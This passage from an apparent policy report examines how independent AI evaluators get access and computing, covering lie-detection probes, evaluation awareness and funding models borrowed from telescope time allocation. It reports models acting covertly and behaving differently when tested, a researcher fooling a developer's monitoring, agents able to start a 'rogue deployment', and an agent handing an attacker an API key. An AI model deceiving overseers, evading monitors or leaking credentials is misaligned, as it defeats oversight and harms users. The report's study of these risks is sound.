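| Gemma | 0.791 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen | 0.697 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
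| Average | 0.698 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

On Gemma, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and their word probabilities scores 0.932, and one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scores 0.930. At that level of quality, one layer of activations is worth about 2,900 transcripts. The extra transcripts would take little computing to generate, since each reply is only a sentence or two. Labelling them might be harder, because someone has to know which replies are lies.

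The number of transcripts needed to make up for not seeing a hidden layer differs a lot between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities match about 180 with a hidden layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers reach only 0.884, while 100 transcripts with one layer reach 0.983. On Gemma, 180 transcripts with a hidden layer reach 0.952, which no tested number of transcripts reached without one. An auditor who knew only Gemma's results might accept more queries in place of activations, and then find that they are a poor substitute on Qwen.

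Small differences near the top of the AUROC scale matter in practice. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor wants to catch 90 percent of the lies. At an AUROC of 0.90, the probe would also flag about 30 percent of the honest replies. At 0.98, it would flag about 5 percent. If only one reply in a thousand were a lie, the auditor would still have to look through more than 50 false alarms for each lie caught.

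With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe about 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers, performed about as well as the best neural probe. An auditor who could see the relevant activations could easily tell whether the model was following an instruction to lie.

However, the text-only auditor was weaker than it needed to be. Its probe received a compressed count of the word fragments in the question and reply, and had no general knowledge. The lies in this audit were false answers to simple factual questions, so a capable language model could probably have caught nearly all of them by checking the facts. The experiment did not include this worthwhile use of computing.

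### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Auditors of a new model will seldom have labelled examples of the lies they are looking for, so Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three other kinds of lie without retraining them. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question. In the second, the model deliberately picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribes its own character, for example by calling itself selfish when it normally calls itself supportive.

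With all the data and all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 that catches 90 percent of lies would also flag about three quarters of honest replies. For multiple-choice lies, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. When given only text and word probabilities, they scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56.

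More training data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts reduced the average AUROC on these lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe used hidden layers. AUROC fell in seven combinations of model and lie type and rose in four. The probes probably learned features specific to lying under instruction, and learned them more thoroughly with more examples. Larger probes did slightly better on new kinds of lie, by 0.03 on average.

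For an auditor, 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99. Collecting a wider variety of lies would be more useful than collecting more of one kind or seeing deeper layers. That variety takes computing, because someone has to run the model in many different situations to produce the examples.

### What the study's "compute" leaves out

This study barely varies computing in the ordinary sense, so it does not show that computing matters little for detecting lies and manipulation. The largest probe blocks in any of the three audits had 200,000 parameters. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for one layer of Kimi K2 would have more than a million times as many.

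The researchers ran the four language models only to replay existing transcripts and record probabilities and activations. The successful runs took 7.3 GPU-hours, or less than $20 at the rate assumed earlier. Training the probes took about 3,700 GPU-hours across the three audits, mostly because the researchers repeated each combination 64 times and searched over many settings. They did this to map the trade-offs, and a real auditor would need to train only a few probes.

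When testing frontier models, evaluators spend most of their GPU time running the model, which Goyal and colleagues count as data. The results are more encouraging if data and probe size both count as computing. Without access to the model's hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC for detecting familiar lies by about 0.17. But generating 3,000 short replies takes far less computing than 3,000 long agent runs, and it is unclear whether the same curves would hold at that scale.

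The scores are also lower bounds on what an auditor could do, because the researchers tried only certain probe designs. A clever auditor with the same access might do better with other designs, or by choosing each query in light of earlier answers, which these probes could not do. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a low level of access is inadequate, except where there is a separate reason to think so, as with the yes-or-no answers in the second audit.

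The audited models are also a limitation. Two of the three audits used classifiers so small that the largest probes had over a hundred times as many parameters as the model. An auditor's tools will usually be much smaller than a frontier model. The language models are more realistic, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one audit task, with benchmark data. None of the three audits involved agents or fine-tuning.

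### Hidden objectives and models that recognise tests

Goyal and colleagues cite some evidence from a harder audit task. In an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025, teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but it does not show how much the weights and the training data each contributed.

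Other results are less favourable to white-box methods. Prompt-only tools did well in *AuditBench*, and Goyal and colleagues mention a study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box probes for deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Deeper access seems to help with hidden objectives, but by an amount that depends on the tools available.

The strongest reason to think that computing cannot replace access is that models sometimes recognise tests. More runs make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct a bias that affects every run. In the o3 experiment, the model acted covertly in 13.2 percent of runs with its speculation about tests and 24.2 percent without it. An evaluator could estimate the first figure to within about 7 percentage points with 100 ordinary runs, and to within 0.7 points with 10,000. If the second figure is closer to how the model behaves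 in real use, the estimate from 10,000 runs would still be about 11 points too low.

Apollo Research concluded in May 2026 that evaluators should assume models always recognize when they are being tested and that this always affects black-box results. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because some tests give a model no reason to behave differently. Apollo Research also tests models for developers and would benefit from the access it recommends. Still, an evaluator with only black-box access often cannot tell whether a particular result is affected, so the assumption is a sensible precaution for claims about deception.

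The o3 experiment required editing the model's chain of thought, but not access to its activations. The case for full white-box access rests on a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and found signs of this awareness in 16 percent of cases where the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased slightly.

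Changing activations can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests, so the disturbance might cause some of the extra misbehaviour. An evaluator could check this by making equally large changes in random directions and seeing whether misbehaviour also increases. Each of these controls requires another full set of runs. So even where access to a model's internals is essential, an evaluator needs computing to learn much from it.

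Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, the right to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safety measures. It also recommends that if a developer's own staff suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, outside evaluators be able to do the same, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The second recommendation seems a reasonable minimum, because otherwise outsiders would be checking the developer's claim with a test that the developer itself thought inadequate.

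Access to the chain of thought may also become less useful. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Evaluators would then depend more on activations.

### Access and computing without a sound method

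An evaluator can have plenty of computing power and full access to a model's internals and still learn little. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point about access. The piece appeared after leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and it discusses how to make the results useful. The same argument applies to computing, since running a badly designed test a million times does not produce evidence for the claim being tested.

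In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. One of the results on unfamiliar lies shows why these questions matter. On Qwen, the probe scored 0.870 at detecting false denials of knowledge, but most of the honest replies in that test were admissions that the model knew the answer. When Goyal and colleagues compared only replies that denied knowledge, some truthfully and some not, the score fell to 0.624, which suggests that the probe had largely learned to tell "no" from "yes".

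In that case, the auditor had activations from six layers and 3,000 training transcripts, and neither would have revealed the mistake. The comparison that did reveal it needed almost no extra computing. An auditor who had been given GPU time but had not thought of that comparison would have measured the same misleading number more precisely.

The field does not yet have settled methods for testing many of the most important claims. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that current leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together cannot give assurance about how a system performs across domains and user groups. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) similarly consider many existing evaluation practices poorly suited to agents. This is a reason to spend some of the available computing on checking the tests themselves,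 for example by seeing whether they find problems researchers have deliberately planted.

### Which audits would benefit from more computing

The value of more computing depends mainly on whether the model's outputs can answer the auditor's question. If so, the auditor can usually become more certain by running the model more often. Otherwise, the auditor first needs some further form of access, and then computing to use it well.

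| What the auditor wants to know | What more computing provides | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model errs, refuses or favours one group | Much greater precision | Inputs that resemble real use |
| Whether a rare fault ever occurs | A much better chance of seeing it | Confidence that the model behaves normally during tests |
| Whether the model has a dangerous ability | More attempts, more agent scaffolds, and fine-tuning | Permission to fine-tune, and a version without safety training |
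| Whether the answers come from the right model | Little, if the auditor sees only the answers | Activations, or a copy on a trusted machine |
| Whether a reply is a lie | A partial substitute for activations on some models | Varied examples of lies, and preferably one hidden layer |
| Whether the model hides its objectives or behaves differently in tests | Repeated runs and controls | An editable chain of thought, activations and steering |

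The case for computing is strongest in the first two rows, as long as the model does not recognise the test. Testing for dangerous abilities also takes a lot of computing, because the auditor has to try several scaffolds. A grant of API credits alone would help much less in the last three rows.

For detecting lies, access to one layer near the model's output might help an auditor more than a large grant. That layer produced most of the improvement, and the deeper layers added little except on Mistral. A developer unwilling to open the whole model could offer that layer, with enough computing for the auditor to collect varied examples. This might not work on a frontier model, but the developer already has every level of access and could test it by running the seven-step procedure on its own model.

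With an open-weight model, computing is much more likely to be the main constraint. An auditor with enough computing could attempt the work in every row of the table, but would lack any training data, or any version of the model without safety training, that the developer has not released.

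## Who supplies evaluators' computing today, and on what terms

An auditor who wants to test an open-weight model can rent processors from any company that offers them. For a closed-weight model, the developer usually provides the computing and the permission to test, often for free. Cloud companies, charitable donors and governments also support evaluators' work. Donors and governments usually commit money for a fixed period, but a developer that donates access to its own model can generally end it at any time.

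### Credits from developers

Well-known evaluators negotiate their own arrangements with developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that several developers also give METR free access for research when it isn't evaluating anything for them.

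Other researchers apply to a programme. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) collected the published terms of programmes that African evaluation teams had used. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both grant credits for a particular project, after which the researcher must reapply. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long a grant lasts, and renews grants at its own discretion. Neither company discloses what recipients may publish, beyond applying its usual usage policy. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a paper that embarrasses the company would count against the next application.

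Even evaluators with credits may be unable to use them fast enough. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said that before a release, a developer often gives them a single endpoint (an address for sending requests to the model) with a rate limit, which they must share with other testers. Some now get days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to get.

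If five testers share an endpoint that accepts 2 million tokens a minute, each can send about 4 billion tokens in seven days of constant use. An agent that takes 100 long steps reads about 10 million tokens per run, so each tester can complete about 400 runs, assuming that repeated text counts towards the limit. If the model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a tester has a one in three chance of seeing it. With 28 days, the chance would be about 80 percent. More credits would not change either chance, because the rate limit and the deadline determine the number of runs.

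Some tests also need things that credits can't buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

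API credits also buy a slightly different product from the one most people use. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 benchmark questions through the API and through ChatGPT's public chat page, with and without web search, three times each. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the API and the chat page. But turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it changed which of the two scored higher. The researchers had to automate browser sessions to collect the chat answers. An auditor who wants to check a claim about ChatGPT may have to do the same, even if OpenAI provides ample API credits.

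Donated credits can also have too few limits, as the theft of METR's API key in March 2026 showed. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the AI-written program had disabled the login page protecting them. The attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it. METR was not paying for the tokens, so no bill would have stopped the attacker, and that kind of key could not have a spending limit at the time. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

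Two months later, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems again. Free access to models makes an evaluator worth attacking. That risk gives the developer a legitimate reason to keep the power to cancel a key immediately, which complicates any promise not to withdraw credits.

### Cloud and academic programmes

Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, give researchers credits for renting machines. For work on open-weight models, these credits are more useful than API credits because researchers can load the weights and inspect the whole model. According to Adan and colleagues, AWS credits expire after 12 months and Google's expire at the end of each cycle, after which researchers compete for them again. Oracle ties its credits to a project. None of the programmes they examined renews automatically.

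The amounts can be enough for good work on small models. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used eight A100 GPUs on free Microsoft credits to train and test InkubaLM, a language model with 0.4 billion parameters. An auditor would need two servers, each with eight of the newer H100s, just to load the much larger Kimi K2. Renting one of those servers for a year would cost about $175,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

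Researchers often have to combine several programmes. IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, drew on Oracle credits, OpenAI's programme, a Google academic programme, a grant from Cohere For AI and the Lacuna Fund, a charity-backed fund for datasets. Each had its own application and end date.

### Philanthropy

Cash grants let evaluators choose where to buy computing, and most charitable donors have less at stake in the results than a developer does. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave the research nonprofit $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support three months later. Epoch AI can presumably spend some of the general support on computing too.

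Philanthropy can also make an evaluator dependent on one funder. Coefficient Giving has donated about $47.8 million to Epoch AI since June 2022, about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. If Coefficient Giving stopped its support, Epoch AI would struggle to replace the money. Epoch AI also does paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It says that full editorial independence is one of the factors it considers when choosing whom to work with.

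METR has a wider range of donors, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. An earlier policy, as elizabethbarnes described it, allowed donations from individual employees of AI labs as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR has since become stricter about donations but still relies on free tokens.

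Most of METR's work combines the two kinds of support. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Donors supported METR's work, but only the developers could provide the models.

METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens for a while, though it would have less to spend on staff. The theft allows a very rough estimate of the cost. Since $600,000 of extra use in three weeks did not stand out, METR's normal use may be of a similar size, which would cost about $10.4 million a year at list prices. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Buying tokens would make METR more secure when it tests public models, but would not give it the right to test unreleased ones.

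### Governments and paid evaluators

Government institutes mainly supply computing to their own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute ran models in all three joint tests that an international network of such institutes has published. It also supports outsiders, and METR lists it as a donor but does not give an amount. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, but this contract is a small part of METR's income. Evaluators usually qualify for this kind of support by working with the institute, and they could lose it if the government or budget changes.

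Developers have also begun to pay outside evaluators on a larger scale. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

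### How many investigations the money would buy

METR reportedly estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million, so these sums can be compared by how many such investigations they could fund. The numbers below are upper limits, because the estimate is a minimum and most of the money has other uses.

| Source | Amount | Investigations at $10 million | Who could stop it |
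|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits for one eight-GPU server | About $175,000 a year | 2 percent of one | The cloud company |
| OpenAI's credits for the August 2026 investigation | $400,000 at list price | 4 percent of one | OpenAI |
| Computing grant to Epoch AI | $600,000 | 6 percent of one | One donor |
| General support for Epoch AI, October 2026 | $22.7 million | 2 | The same donor |
| Six months of commitments to METR | $71 million | 7 | Many donors, each for its own share |
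| Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation | $1 billion over five years | 100, or 20 a year | Anthropic |

METR's $71 million also has to pay for studies of what AI agents can do, tracking of whether AI is speeding up its own development, and tests of developers' monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*. If METR spent a fifth of the money on investigating incidents, it could afford one investigation.

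The need is probably larger than that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR wants deep investigations of only the most serious incidents, but if a quarter of the 44 qualified, investigating them would cost at least $110 million. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. This would require retraining versions of the model, which only the developer could do for a closed model.

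A company that the evaluators would be investigating provides by far the largest sum. Whether this matters depends on what the company can control through its funding.

### Authority over design and authority over infrastructure

Adan and colleagues propose a framework for describing this control, called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and how to present the findings. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will.

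The framework's other three parts describe the results of this division. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use the resources, including for how long. Adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the question and suit the setting where people will use the model. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its target, publish its results, repeat the test and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

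Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, using public documents. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled their disagreements.

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | African evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Multilingual joint test; studies of medical chatbots and fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test; not assessed in the other two |
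| Shared | Outside Africa | Joint test of agents | Minimal |
| African | Outside Africa | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African | Partly African | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African | African | Sunbird AI's speech study; SAfriSenti | High |
| African | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |

Projects in which Africans controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The Uhura team, for example, designed its own benchmark but ran it on closed models through commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. It could publish what it liked, but it saw only inputs and outputs, and losing access would have stopped the work.

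Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their coding of credits also looks uneven. Their stated rule treats provider credits as partial infrastructure authority, and they coded Lelapa AI that way, but they coded Uhura and AfroBench, which also ran on credits, as having none. They may have done so because Lelapa AI owned the model it tested and needed only machines, while the other teams also needed someone else's models, a difference that matters a great deal for frontier audits.

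Neither of the two highly independent projects needed much computing. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost about $50 at the rate used here, for its study of speech recognition. The SAfriSenti team, which studied sentiment in tweets in five Southern African languages, used university computers and some paid cloud services, with no outside funding. Both worked with models they could run themselves. They are good evidence that a modest grant can make an evaluator independent when it has the model's weights, but they don't show that a larger grant would do the same for an evaluator of a closed model.

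Ten institutes, mostly from rich countries, took part in the three joint tests held from November 2024 to July 2025. In every test, the institutes that led it also ran the models. In the test of agents, Kenya's institute built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada's institute, like Kenya's, has no recorded runs in any of the tests, so national income doesn't fully explain which institutes ran the models. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

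The division may have affected the quality of the results. In the test of agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scorers.

The earlier multilingual test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The Gemma model fits on one H100, so Kenya's institute could have rerun that part of the test for $2.50 an hour if it had the right to reuse Singapore's prompts and scoring tools. It had no documented right to repeat the evaluation, and a grant of GPU time would not have provided one.

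Adan and colleagues plan to apply PAAI to evaluators in rich countries. Despite having far more money, METR would probably resemble Uhura when it tests closed models, because it designs its own tests but depends on developers to run them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an even clearer division of work, in which three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude models, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results.

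### The pressure to soften findings

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access to private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought short test periods and limited API access both followed from this. Even if the developer makes no threats, an evaluator that wants to test next year's model may soften its wording or decide against an experiment that would take a long argument to get approved.

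METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can resist this pressure. In its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher also disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort. Anthropic still gave METR access close to an employee's in October 2026.

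This is less reassuring about smaller evaluators. METR is well known, so a developer that cut it off would attract attention, but few people would notice if a university group's credits ran out. Readers also cannot easily tell when an evaluator has softened a published report, because a tactful omission looks the same as having nothing to report.

METR discloses some of the influence that AI companies have over what it publishes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three report that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change their conclusions. METR also showed several AI companies its account of its own security incidents before publishing it, and changed some wording. These cases show that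 companies routinely see METR's texts before the public does, though they don't suggest that METR hid anything important.

Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that relies on the company's free tokens doesn't clearly meet the last condition.

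### Ways to protect an evaluator's supply

Having several suppliers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't secure access to each supplier's closed models. METR works with five developers, so losing one would probably not threaten its survival. It would still end METR's pre-release work on that developer's models, because other companies' credits can't be used to run them. Using several suppliers also means more paperwork, as the IrokoBench team's five sources show.

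A grant that the supplier can't withdraw deals with the problem more directly. A donor can make such a grant by paying in advance. A developer could promise a number of tokens, a minimum rate and an end date, and make the promise binding whatever the evaluator finds. It would need to keep the right to cancel a stolen key, but it could agree to issue a new one within a day. The minimum rate matters as much as the number of tokens, because without it a developer could honour the grant but make it useless by slowing the endpoint.

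Disclosure takes little effort and helps readers judge a report, but it can't restore missing evidence. For example, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

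Critics doubt that developers will use such rights narrowly. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Outsiders cannot check this in a particular case unless someone independent also sees the unredacted text.

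The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn these protections into common terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared on 18 September, the same day as Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. It asks for at least five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
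2. Each company should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
4. The company should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Their funding should be secure even if they reach such conclusions.
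5. Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The fourth condition addresses the independence problem most directly, but it mentions only funding, not donated computing, so an evaluator with secure funding for salaries could still lose its tokens. The fifth would cover computing if "tools" includes a senior employee's token budget and rate limits, and a contract should probably say that it does. Accenture, which also helps businesses deploy AI, would fail the first condition if that work brings it significant business with Anthropic.

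The letter refers evaluators to AEF-1, a standard that the Forum last updated in December 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 calls for at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals. It also requires enough computing for exploratory and repeated tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the evaluation. METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce were early adopters. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations that had an African evaluator against the standard and found that none documented all its conditions, though they think few academic evaluations anywhere would.

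Both documents depend on developers agreeing to them. An evaluator can refuse worse terms, but the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator. The conditions would have more force if someone other than the developer funded the evaluator.

### Three ways to fund a common pool

A common pool would distribute money for computing among evaluators, so that they would not have to request it from the companies they test. The money could come from a public budget, a levy on developers or a fee for each audit.

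If public money pays for evaluators' computing, the legislature or a ministry could cut it off, but developers could only lobby for that. Public funding also suits work that no company would order, such as investigating an incident the company does not want examined. The main risk is political. A new government may have other priorities, and a government that buys a developer's models or sees the company as a national asset may not welcome unfavorable findings about it. A budget that covers several years would reduce the risk but not remove it.

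If the law required developers to pay a levy and set the amount, no company could punish an evaluator by withholding its share, and only the legislature could end the scheme. Funding eleven investigations a year at $10 million each would take $27.5 million a year from each of four developers. That is about a seventh of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation. A voluntary levy would be much weaker, because a developer could leave after a harsh report and others might follow. In either case, developers should have no say in which evaluators receive the money.

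With a fee per audit, the pool's income would rise with the number of models to check. But if developers pick their auditors, they can switch after an unfavourable result, and auditors will know this, so the pool would have to collect the fee before the audit began and assign the auditor itself. Even then, a developer could reduce the pool's income by releasing fewer models or calling a new model an update to an old one. Fees would also provide little money for investigating incidents between audits, unless the pool set some aside.

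A levy fixed by law seems best protected from the companies being examined, and a public contribution could support it when several developers have a bad year. A fee could also be useful for routine checks.

Under any of these arrangements, a developer could still refuse to run a closed model for the pool's evaluators. The pool could partly solve this by collecting the levy in tokens instead of money, under terms that set a minimum rate and a guaranteed period. Developers might prefer this, since the computing may cost them only about a fifth of its list price. Evaluators would get computing on the models they need to test, but the developer would still operate the machines, so someone would have to check that it delivered the promised model at the promised speed.

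## Allocating time by peer-reviewed proposals

Auditors will probably ask for more computing than a common pool holds, so whoever runs the pool will have to choose among them. User facilities have for decades had experts rank written proposals to make this kind of choice. Auditors could use much of this system, but it would have to move faster. The call for proposals to use the James Webb Space Telescope comes out 11 months before the first observations, while some auditors get a new model a week before its release.

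### From call to report

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the science programmes of Webb and of the older Hubble telescope. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, describe how it chose Webb's observations for July 2026 to June 2027:

1. On 1 August 2025, STScI published a call for proposals.
2. Astronomers sent in 2,930 proposals, most of them by 15 October. Each made a scientific case and justified the hours it requested.
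3. STScI disqualified 75 proposals for breaking rules on matters such as length, format and anonymity.
4. About 550 reviewers graded the rest. For larger requests, panels gave preliminary grades, then met in February to discuss the top 30 to 35 percent and grade them again.
5. Each panel had a budget of N hours, in proportion to the hours that teams had requested from it. It ranked the best proposals until they added up to 2N hours.
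6. STScI's director considered the rankings and announced 254 winners on 13 March 2026.
7. Technical staff began checking whether the telescope could carry out each observation as planned, and whether it repeated an earlier one.

Other facilities check feasibility earlier. Hubble's reviewers grade it along with the science, according to STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*. They give each project three equally weighted grades, for its impact within its specialty, its impact beyond that specialty, and its suitability and feasibility. A team has to show that it needs Hubble and that the planned observations are accurate enough to answer the question.

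INCITE is the main programme through which the US Department of Energy shares two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora. According to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, applicants write proposals of up to 15 pages and include measurements of how well their programs run on many processors at once. Outside scientists judge the merit of the research, while the computing centres' staff judge whether the team is ready to use the machine. A committee of managers makes the awards, subject to the department's approval. Winners report their progress every quarter.

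X-ray light sources allocate time in much the same way, but in shorter cycles. Diamond Light Source, the UK's national X-ray facility, takes standard proposals twice a year. It also gives some groups of laboratories a shared block of time, and they decide among themselves which samples to examine. A similar block of computing time could suit an auditing group, since it seldom knows months ahead which models it will want to test.

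| Programme | Deadline | Decision | Start | Time requested for each hour available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, Cycle 6 | 1 October 2026 | March 2027 | July 2027 | 18 hours |
| Hubble, Cycle 34 | 16 April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | 7.5 hours |
| INCITE, awards for 2027 | 15 June 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 | About 2 hours (2026 awards) |

Most of the Webb dates come from a timeline STScI (2026) published in January. Astronomers submitted 3,639 proposals for Webb's Cycle 6, about a quarter more than the year before, according to the news page that carries STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. STScI (2026) counted 884 proposals for Hubble.

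AI may have caused some of the increase by making proposals easier to write. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn astronomers not to treat the selection as a lottery in which more entries improve their chances. Anecdotally, the people who led the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. An auditing pool would attract applicants who routinely use AI agents, so it would probably need a limit on proposals per team from the start.

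INCITE's reviewers rated about 125 of the 142 proposals for 2026 (88 percent) as meritorious, but the programme had room for 75. If the 50 or so meritorious proposals it turned down had been audits, some important claims would have gone unchecked for another year.

### Smaller and faster awards

The simplest way for facilities to avoid a full panel review is to spend less effort on small requests. For most of Hubble's smallest proposals, five experts each send in grades without meeting. Webb also uses this method, and its smallest requests succeeded slightly more often than the others in Cycle 5. About one in 9.6 was successful, compared with one in 14.2 in the next size up, according to STScI.

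Directors also keep some time to give out themselves. On the Department of Energy's machines, up to 60 percent of the time goes to INCITE and 10 percent to the directors. Most of the rest goes to another competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, whose share of each machine ranges from 10 to 30 percent, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Researchers can ask a director for time year-round, often to collect the measurements they need for an INCITE proposal. An auditor would need similar access, because it is hard to estimate how much computing time a new test will take without trying it.

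Astronomers can also win telescope time for an event that has not happened, such as the next nearby supernova. If it happens, they ask the telescope's staff to begin the observation. Webb's Cycle 5 includes seven of these "target of opportunity" projects. Together, these projects may make 31 requests that fit around the existing schedule but only one that disrupts it. CHEOPS, a European satellite that studies planets around other stars, has a monthly fast track that skips scientific review.

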